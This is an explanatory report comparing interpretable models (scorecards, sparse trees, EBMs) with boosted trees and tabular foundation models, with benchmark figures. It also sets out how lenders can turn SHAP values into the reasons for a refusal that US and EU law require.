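A scorecard rounds the weights of a logistic regression to whole points. Developers commonly let 20 points double the odds, so they multiply each log-odds weight by 20/ln 2, or about 28.9. The additive login model from earlier then starts every login at −29 points and adds 43 for a new device and 43 for a new country. Its review threshold of 0.25 becomes 7 points. A customer can work out that using the old phone abroad would still have led to a review, because 43 − 29 = 14, which is above 7.

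A sparse decision tree suits rules that depend on combinations, such as the original login model, which needs only three leaves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes GOSDT, a method that searches for provably optimal trees instead of choosing one split at a time. It minimises the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, so with λ = 0.01 an extra leaf has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. GOSDT requires yes-or-no inputs, so a developer first has to split amounts and ages at thresholds. Billa and colleagues also found that methods which optimise sparsity take much longer to train.

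| Model | What a reader can check without SHAP | Where it becomes hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Any score, and the effect of any change, by hand | Dozens of rows, or many rows for combinations |
| Sparse tree | The full rule for every case | More than perhaps 20 leaves |
| EBM | A feature's effect at every value, and each joint effect | 30 curves and 10 heat maps are already 40 charts |
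| Trees with one split | The same curves, with no joint effects | Many features |
| Monotonic constraints | The direction of an effect for all inputs | The rest of the ensemble stays unreadable |
| Interaction constraints | Which features can affect one another | Groups of three or more features |

Rudin cites research that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. An EBM with 30 features exceeds that limit. A developer can study it over several days, but an analyst with two minutes per alert cannot. The analyst would see a bar chart of the largest terms, which looks much like a SHAP chart, but each bar is part of the model's actual calculation. Correlated features make EBMs harder to interpret too, because the curve for age may make sense only together with the curve for length of credit history.

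### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a hospital project in the 1990s. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They compared the models by AUC, which here is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. A neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

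The hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. As a result, a rule-learning program trained on the same data as the network learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Sending these patients home because of that rule would have been dangerous. The researchers could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

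Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a forerunner of the EBM. This earlier model showed the asthma effect as a separate term that a doctor could question and a developer could remove. A SHAP summary plot of a boosted model would probably have revealed the problem too, but fixing it would have been harder, because an ensemble may use asthma together with other features in hundreds of trees. Retraining without the asthma column could let a related feature, such as asthma medication, take its place.

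### How large the gap is

On ordinary tabular data, the accuracy gap between EBMs and boosted trees is often tiny. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six kinds of model on 24 real datasets and 16 synthetic ones. On the real datasets, LightGBM had a mean AUC of 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, with XGBoost within 0.0001 of the EBM. On average, LightGBM correctly ranked 14 more of every 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case than the EBM did. Over all 40 datasets, the EBM had the best average rank. The study's own, more compact models lost more accuracy, falling behind by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points.

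*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and tried up to 201 settings for each model. Averages hide differences between tasks, so the table gives separate AUCs for six of the classification tasks, after tuning and averaging over several settings.

| Task | Linear | EBM | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
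| German loan applicants | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| Android malware | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Bank marketing | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Customer churn | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.922 |
| Airline satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

For credit-card default and malware, a team would lose almost no accuracy by choosing the EBM. The linear model is clearly worse at predicting default and far worse at predicting churn, so Rudin's claim holds better for modern additive models than for plain logistic regression. The EBM loses more accuracy on the airline data, where it ranks 1.4 percent of pairs wrongly (an AUC of 0.986), compared with 0.5 percent for CatBoost (0.995). The gap is even larger in some regression tasks, such as predicting the noise of aircraft wings, where the EBM's typical error was 45 percent higher than CatBoost's.

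A team can't easily tell in advance which kind of task it has. Billa and colleagues compared seven interpretable classifiers on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. Measures of a dataset's complexity did not help predict which model would do best.

Most of these results also come from random splits of the data, which can overstate how well a model will detect future fraud. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes tests on later data and on unseen groups such as new hospitals, but the benchmark's rankings do not cover EBMs. A fraud team therefore has to measure the accuracy gap on its own data, using payments made after the training period.

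### Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate option

TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model with a 400-point lead should win on about ten datasets for each one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full ranking of 99 entries as of October 2026. The next table lists selected entries for the 38 classification datasets. The last column converts the ratings into the expected share of datasets on which each entry beats a tuned EBM.

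| Model | Elo | Expected wins against a tuned EBM |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1,929 | 97% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,920 | 97% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,845 | 96% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,416 | 66% |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,400 | 64% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,365 | 59% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,302 | |
| EBM, default settings | 1,245 | 42% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,225 | 39% |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1,185 | 34% |
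| Linear, tuned | 1,070 | 21% |

Based on Elo ratings, a tuned EBM should lose to LightGBM on about two datasets in three, though a loss in the third decimal place counts as much as a larger one. The "tuned" entries also average over several settings. With default settings, the EBM rates slightly higher than XGBoost and LightGBM, so a team that switches from an EBM to XGBoost and never tunes it may gain no accuracy. The EBM had a small advantage in the 2025 results because the benchmark's one-hour time limit did not stop its training.

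The top three models in the table are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. To classify a new login, the network reads it alongside labelled logins from the service and predicts its class without further training. LightGBM, the best boosted method, ranks 25th. In September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten already consisted entirely of foundation models and highly optimised systems that combine many models. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* describes another benchmark of 189 classification tasks, on which the newer foundation models won about 83 percent of comparisons.

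Boosted trees kept their lead longer on large or grouped data. In June 2026, *Beyond IID* found that traditional models still dominated on such data, and that the foundation models it tested did well only up to about 100,000 rows. By October, newer foundation models held the top 11 places for classification on the same benchmark, and CatBoost was 16th of 41. At least one of these newer models also beats tuned boosted trees on tables with up to a million rows.

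The usual defence of boosted trees with SHAP is weaker now that foundation models are more accurate and EBMs, or simpler models, are more transparent. Boosted trees still run quickly on ordinary processors, and they don't need thousands of customer records at hand to make a prediction. They also permit exact SHAP values and exact counterfactual searches. A team that switches to a foundation model for accuracy loses these tools, which are the best available for explaining predictions. TreeSHAP doesn't work on neural networks, so their SHAP values have to be estimated by sampling. With 1,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 100,000 predictions. Erickson and colleagues (2025) found that TabICL, a foundation model, needed about 1.5 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a graphics processor. At that rate, the explanation would take two and a half minutes.

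### What a small gap is worth

A difference in AUC is a poor measure of how many more frauds a team will catch, because the team reviews only the highest scores. In an example with invented numbers, a payment service handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its analysts can review 2,000 alerts. A boosted classifier puts 60 percent of the frauds among those alerts, and an EBM puts 59 percent. The boosted model catches ten more frauds a day, or 3,650 a year, which add up to 730,000 dollars at an average loss of 200 dollars per fraud. With the boosted model, the analysts also hold up ten fewer genuine payments a day.

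Suppose the boosted model relies on a shortcut, such as a code that one payment terminal used to attach to most stolen cards. When the terminal's software changes, the share of frauds caught drops from 60 to 30 percent. The team notices eight weeks later, when disputed payments come in. By then the model has missed an additional 16,800 frauds, worth about 3.4 million dollars. If someone would have spotted the code in the EBM's curves before launch, one such failure offsets the gains from several years of the boosted model's better detection.

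| Gap in frauds caught | Extra frauds caught per year | One prevented failure cancels the gain of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 365 | 46 years |
| 1 point | 3,650 | 4.6 years |
| 3 points | 10,950 | 1.5 years |

This comparison should include only failures that the team would otherwise have missed. A SHAP summary plot would probably have shown the terminal code too, and a test on later data might have caught the problem without any explanation of the model. The boosted model is probably the better choice if the gap is three points and testing is careful, but it hardly seems worth the risk for a tenth of a point.

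If the two models disagree on 10 percent of frauds, the test data must contain about 3,800 labelled frauds before a one-point gap between the models reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The payment service collects that many in four days. An intrusion team that sees 20 attacks a year would need about 190 years, and a one-point gap would mean only one extra missed attack every five years. The team has more reason to worry that a model will miss an entire type of attack.

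### Using SHAP to design a transparent model

A team can also use a complex model to find patterns and then build those patterns into a simple one. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this with the health records of 220,341 people in Scotland aged 50 or older, 8,489 of whom had a fall or related injury within a year. They explained a random survival forest with SHAP and turned the results into recommendations for a Cox model, which multiplies a baseline risk by e raised to a weighted sum of the features. They recommended dropping 15 of the 59 candidate features, using curves for age, frailty, body-mass index and area deprivation, and letting age interact with four other features, including stroke and osteoporosis.

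The C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, rose from 0.715 to 0.719. The 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from 0.001 to 0.007, so the gain is probably real but small. The new model had 70 parameters and the old one had 73.

The method helped more when there were more features to choose from. With all 409 available features, the C-index rose from 0.713 to 0.722 while the number of parameters fell from 423 to 129. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious, also improved, from 0.846 to 0.952. Both comparisons are with another Cox model, so they don't measure the remaining accuracy gap between the method and a complex model. The test patients also came from the same region as the training data.

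This seems one of the safest uses of SHAP. A misleading value can prompt the developer to try a useless interaction, but the developer can see that term in the finished model and test it on new patients. Nobody has to trust the SHAP values when making a decision. The choice between correlated features can still be arbitrary, so repeating the procedure with several retrained models would be wise.

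A foundation model can also select the interactions for an EBM. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with four interactions selected this way had an average rank of 2.26 on a collection of regression datasets, compared with 3.30 for XGBoost. If this works equally well for classification, a team could get some of a foundation model's accuracy in a model it can plot.

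### Why teams choose what they choose

Accuracy is only one influence on which model a team uses. Erickson and colleagues believe that practitioners prefer boosted trees to deep learning mainly because the software is better written and maintained. Rudin argues that interpretable models are less common than they could be because universities train researchers in deep learning and seldom in interpretable methods, software packages offered little support for such methods when she wrote, and a company can't easily charge for each use of a three-rule model that anyone can copy. These are experienced researchers' impressions, not survey results, and Rudin's point about software applies less today because InterpretML is free and simple to run. The law can also restrict which models a team may use.

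The comparison takes little time, so habit is a poor reason to skip it. In the 2025 TabArena tests, an EBM with default settings took a median of 4.7 seconds per 1,000 rows to train. If training time grows in proportion to the data, a team could train one on a million payments in about 80 minutes and see how many frauds it would miss.

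## Turning SHAP values into the reasons the law requires

A lender that keeps its boosted classifier must still explain why it refuses applicants. The law treats the reason for a refusal, advice on what to change, and evidence for an auditor as separate matters, so a lender can use SHAP values to meet one duty and still fail to meet another.

### What US lenders have to state

The 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require American lenders that refuse credit to state their reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". A lender can't simply tell applicants that they missed a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

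The central requirement in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation is that reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. But it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

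The interpretation gives two examples of how to select the reasons. The lender can name the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average among applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or below the average among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

For an additive model, interventional SHAP values reproduce both methods exactly if the lender uses the right group as the background data. This equivalence no longer holds when features interact, and the interpretation gives no formula for dividing a joint effect among the features.

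The CFPB also published two circulars on complex models, but withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), ruled out the excuse that a model is too complicated or opaque to understand. The second, from 2023, warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on a sample form if it was not the real reason.

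The duty itself remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 rule removed a test for indirect discrimination from Regulation B but left the notice requirements alone. Consumer advocates and lenders disagree about how much guidance of this kind should count. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. America's Credit Unions, a lenders' association, prefers formal rules, which give lenders a chance to comment first (*CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*). Either way, nothing in the regulation exempts a lender because its model is hard to explain.

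### A declined application, step by step

Suppose a model of default risk starts from a margin of −3 and adds 2 for a recent missed payment, 1.5 for high card use (a balance above half the credit limit) and 1 for a short credit history. The lender declines any application with a margin above −1, which corresponds to a default probability of about 27 percent, so it declines everyone with at least two of the three problems. One applicant has a recent missed payment and high card use but a long credit history. The margin is 0.5, so the lender declines the application.

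Of the lender's last 100 applicants, 50 had missed a payment, 20 had high card use and 50 had a short history. The lender approved 50 people. Of those, 30 had none of these problems, 10 had only a missed payment, 5 had only high card use and 5 had only a short history.

To get from the model to a notice, the lender has to:

1. Choose a reference group to serve as the background data.
2. Group related columns. The model may store the card balance and the credit limit separately, but both belong to the reason "card use".
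3. Compute an interventional SHAP value for each group of columns. Against all 100 applicants, the missed payment gets 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, and card use gets 1.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.2.
4. Set aside whatever helped the applicant, here the credit history at −0.5, and rank the rest.
5. Put the top groups into words, such as "balances too high in relation to credit limits".

The table repeats the calculation for four possible references. The 15 narrow passers are the approved applicants with a margin of −1 or −1.5.

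| Reference | Missed payment | Card use | Credit history | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 applicants | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 | Card use |
| The 50 approved applicants | 1.6 | 1.35 | −0.1 | Missed payment |
| The 15 narrow passers | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0 | Card use |
| One applicant with no problems | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | Missed payment |

Half of all applicants have missed a payment, so a missed payment does less to distinguish this applicant from them. Only a fifth of approved applicants have missed one, so it becomes the top reason when the applicant is compared with that group. Missed payments are common again among applicants who were narrowly approved, because a missed payment brought most of them so close to the limit.

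The CFPB's two examples correspond to the first and third rows, which agree on card use here. The approved applicants as a whole are neither of the two groups in the interpretation, so a lender that used them for comparison would have to show that its results were substantially similar.

A notice with room for two reasons would list the same two in every row. The choice of reference group therefore matters most when an applicant has more problems than the notice has room to list, which is common when a model uses dozens of features.

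### How much the reference group matters on realistic data

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested this on simulated credit records with a known true risk formula. They sorted the columns into six groups, such as delinquency and revolving credit, and explained 400 declined applications in each of five runs. One reference group was a random sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. The other was the narrow passers whom the model treated most like the declined applicant, judged by how many leaves they shared.

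Switching between these groups changed the top reason for 32 percent of declined applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7 percent. Both groups consist of applicants who narrowly passed, so both seem to fit the CFPB's first example. A lender could therefore follow that example faithfully with either group and, for some applicants, get a different top reason depending on the choice.

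The most extreme case was an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53 percent of a card limit.

| | Random narrow passers | Similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Average card use in the reference group | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Contribution of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Revolving credit is the top reason in one comparison but not a reason in the other. This applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet its age was the second-largest adverse factor in the comparison with the random group. In the simulated formula, a shorter credit history lowers risk when card use is high, so the value is correct for the model. A notice that named "length of credit history" would still confuse the applicant. A monotonic constraint on credit history would prevent most such reasons.

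Sudjianto and Burakov treat each group of columns as a single player, so that balance, limit and card use never contradict one another. As with one-hot columns, a group's value is generally not the sum of its columns' TreeSHAP values, so a lender can't get it by adding up the library's output. With six groups, the exact calculation takes 64 model runs per reference applicant, or 3,200 for 50 reference applicants, which is little computation. But a group's value doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, and someone still has to work that out before writing a specific reason.

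### Lenders, critics and joint effects

Lenders have developed their own versions of the method. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) of the bank Wells Fargo compare the declined applicant with a single acceptable profile and use Shapley's rule to divide the difference in log-odds among the features. They argue that the method works for any model and needs only ordinary model runs. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on it.

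Nair and colleagues do not prescribe a particular profile. They say it is common to use values at or near the best for every feature, but they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The nearest point at which the lender would have approved the application is the most favourable choice for the applicant, because it shows the smallest change needed. However, that point differs between applicants and depends on a boundary that the lender has only estimated.

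Shanklin and colleagues accept the basic method but want the reference to be close to that boundary, because the notice should show where the application fell short of qualifying. By that standard, the applicants in the example who narrowly passed are a better reference than the applicant with no problems.

Because Shapley's rule splits a joint effect among the factors involved, a notice can omit the factor whose correction would lower the log-odds most. Suppose a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley's rule assigns 2 each to the credit history and the card use, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the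 credit bureau had recorded the card balance wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither fault appears in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to justify its ranking by the purpose of the notice. As a simple precaution, the lender could compute both rankings and have someone review the cases where they differ.

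Congress wanted these notices partly because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. A further criticism is that a lender could undermine this purpose by choosing among several defensible reference groups after seeing the results, to keep an awkward reason off the list. BIS cites research by Bordt and colleagues that makes a similar point about post-hoc explanations in general. The obvious remedy is to choose the reference group and the grouping of columns in advance and record both.

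With those safeguards, SHAP values can probably satisfy Regulation B. It requires disclosure of the main factors behind a score, which is close to what SHAP measures, and the official interpretation allows more than one way of selecting them.

### Advice on what to change

Advice to the applicant depends on the lender's cutoff as well as the model. If the applicant in the example paid down the card, the margin would fall from 0.5 to −1, and the lender would approve the application. Suppose a second applicant has the same two problems and a short credit history. Card use has the same SHAP value for both people, 1.2 when measured against all applicants. But paying down the card would lower the second applicant's margin from 1.5 to 0, and the lender would decline the application again.

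Regulation B doesn't require such advice, although Shanklin and colleagues say that one purpose of the notice is to help applicants improve. BIS suggests that a counterfactual, such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", may suit ordinary consumers better than a technical explanation. BIS also quotes a SHAP-style message from insurance supervisors, in which a customer's driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. The message is easy to read, but the customer can't tell whether the driving history raised or lowered the premium, or compared with whom.

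### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's main ruling on explanations of automated credit scores is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), from the Court of Justice (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that produced the assessment told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

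The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The firm must explain this even if the calculation is complex. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the firm believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the person's.

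The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the court reads that phrase broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox points to an earlier ruling, from 2023, that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

SHAP values help with this duty but don't satisfy it alone. They identify which data mattered most for a particular result, and a firm can explain that in plain words. But the person must also be able to understand which of their data the firm used, and a chart of the top four features leaves out most of that data. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out explaining a substitute model, or an average over retrained models that the firm doesn't use.

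The court added that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. SHAP values don't provide this, as the example of the two card users shows, so the firm has to rerun the model with altered data.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organisation using the system, of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also applies when an employee makes the decision based on the system's output.

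The Act classes the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank may therefore owe an explanation under Article 86 for a declined loan but not for a blocked payment, even if it uses the same kind of model for both. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

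SHAP values are useful for Article 13 if the provider also documents the value function, the reference group and the known limits. A chart of SHAP values alone would leave a loan officer guessing what the numbers mean, and the trials with fraud analysts give little reason to expect it to improve decisions. For Article 86, SHAP values help identify the main elements of a decision. The article also requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, and SHAP values don't show whether an employee reviewed the score, could overrule it or relied on something else.

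### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors mostly treat explainability as part of model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or the bank misuses it. In April 2026, American banking agencies replaced the model risk guidance that had been in place since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers boosted classifiers but excludes generative AI, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

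The guidance does not require banks to use SHAP or any other explanation method. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check whether a model's design is sound, alongside comparisons with other models. Under the guidance, banks should also compare predictions with real outcomes, monitor models in use and have independent experts challenge them.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 handbook on model risk. BIS had cited the handbook for the principle that a bank should decide whether a model is explainable enough for its specific use. American banks now have less official guidance on explainability than they did when BIS published its paper in September 2025.

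BIS itself takes a middle position. It reports that SHAP and feature importance were the methods British financial firms used most in a 2024 survey, but it warns that explanations can be unstable or misleading and that nobody has an agreed way to check them. It suggests that supervisors could:

- require several explanation methods, because one may not serve every audience
- ask developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one
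- allow a model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly better and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic way to stop it

The second suggestion puts pressure on banks whose boosted model only slightly outperforms an interpretable scorecard. The third favours lenders that want to keep complex models, although BIS would limit it to small gaps in explainability and consider how risky the use is.

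For a supervisor or auditor, SHAP values are only supporting evidence, since they can't show that a model's predictions are accurate or its refusals lawful. To test the notices, an auditor could recompute the reasons for a sample of last year's refusals using a second defensible reference group, then count how many applicants would have received a different list.
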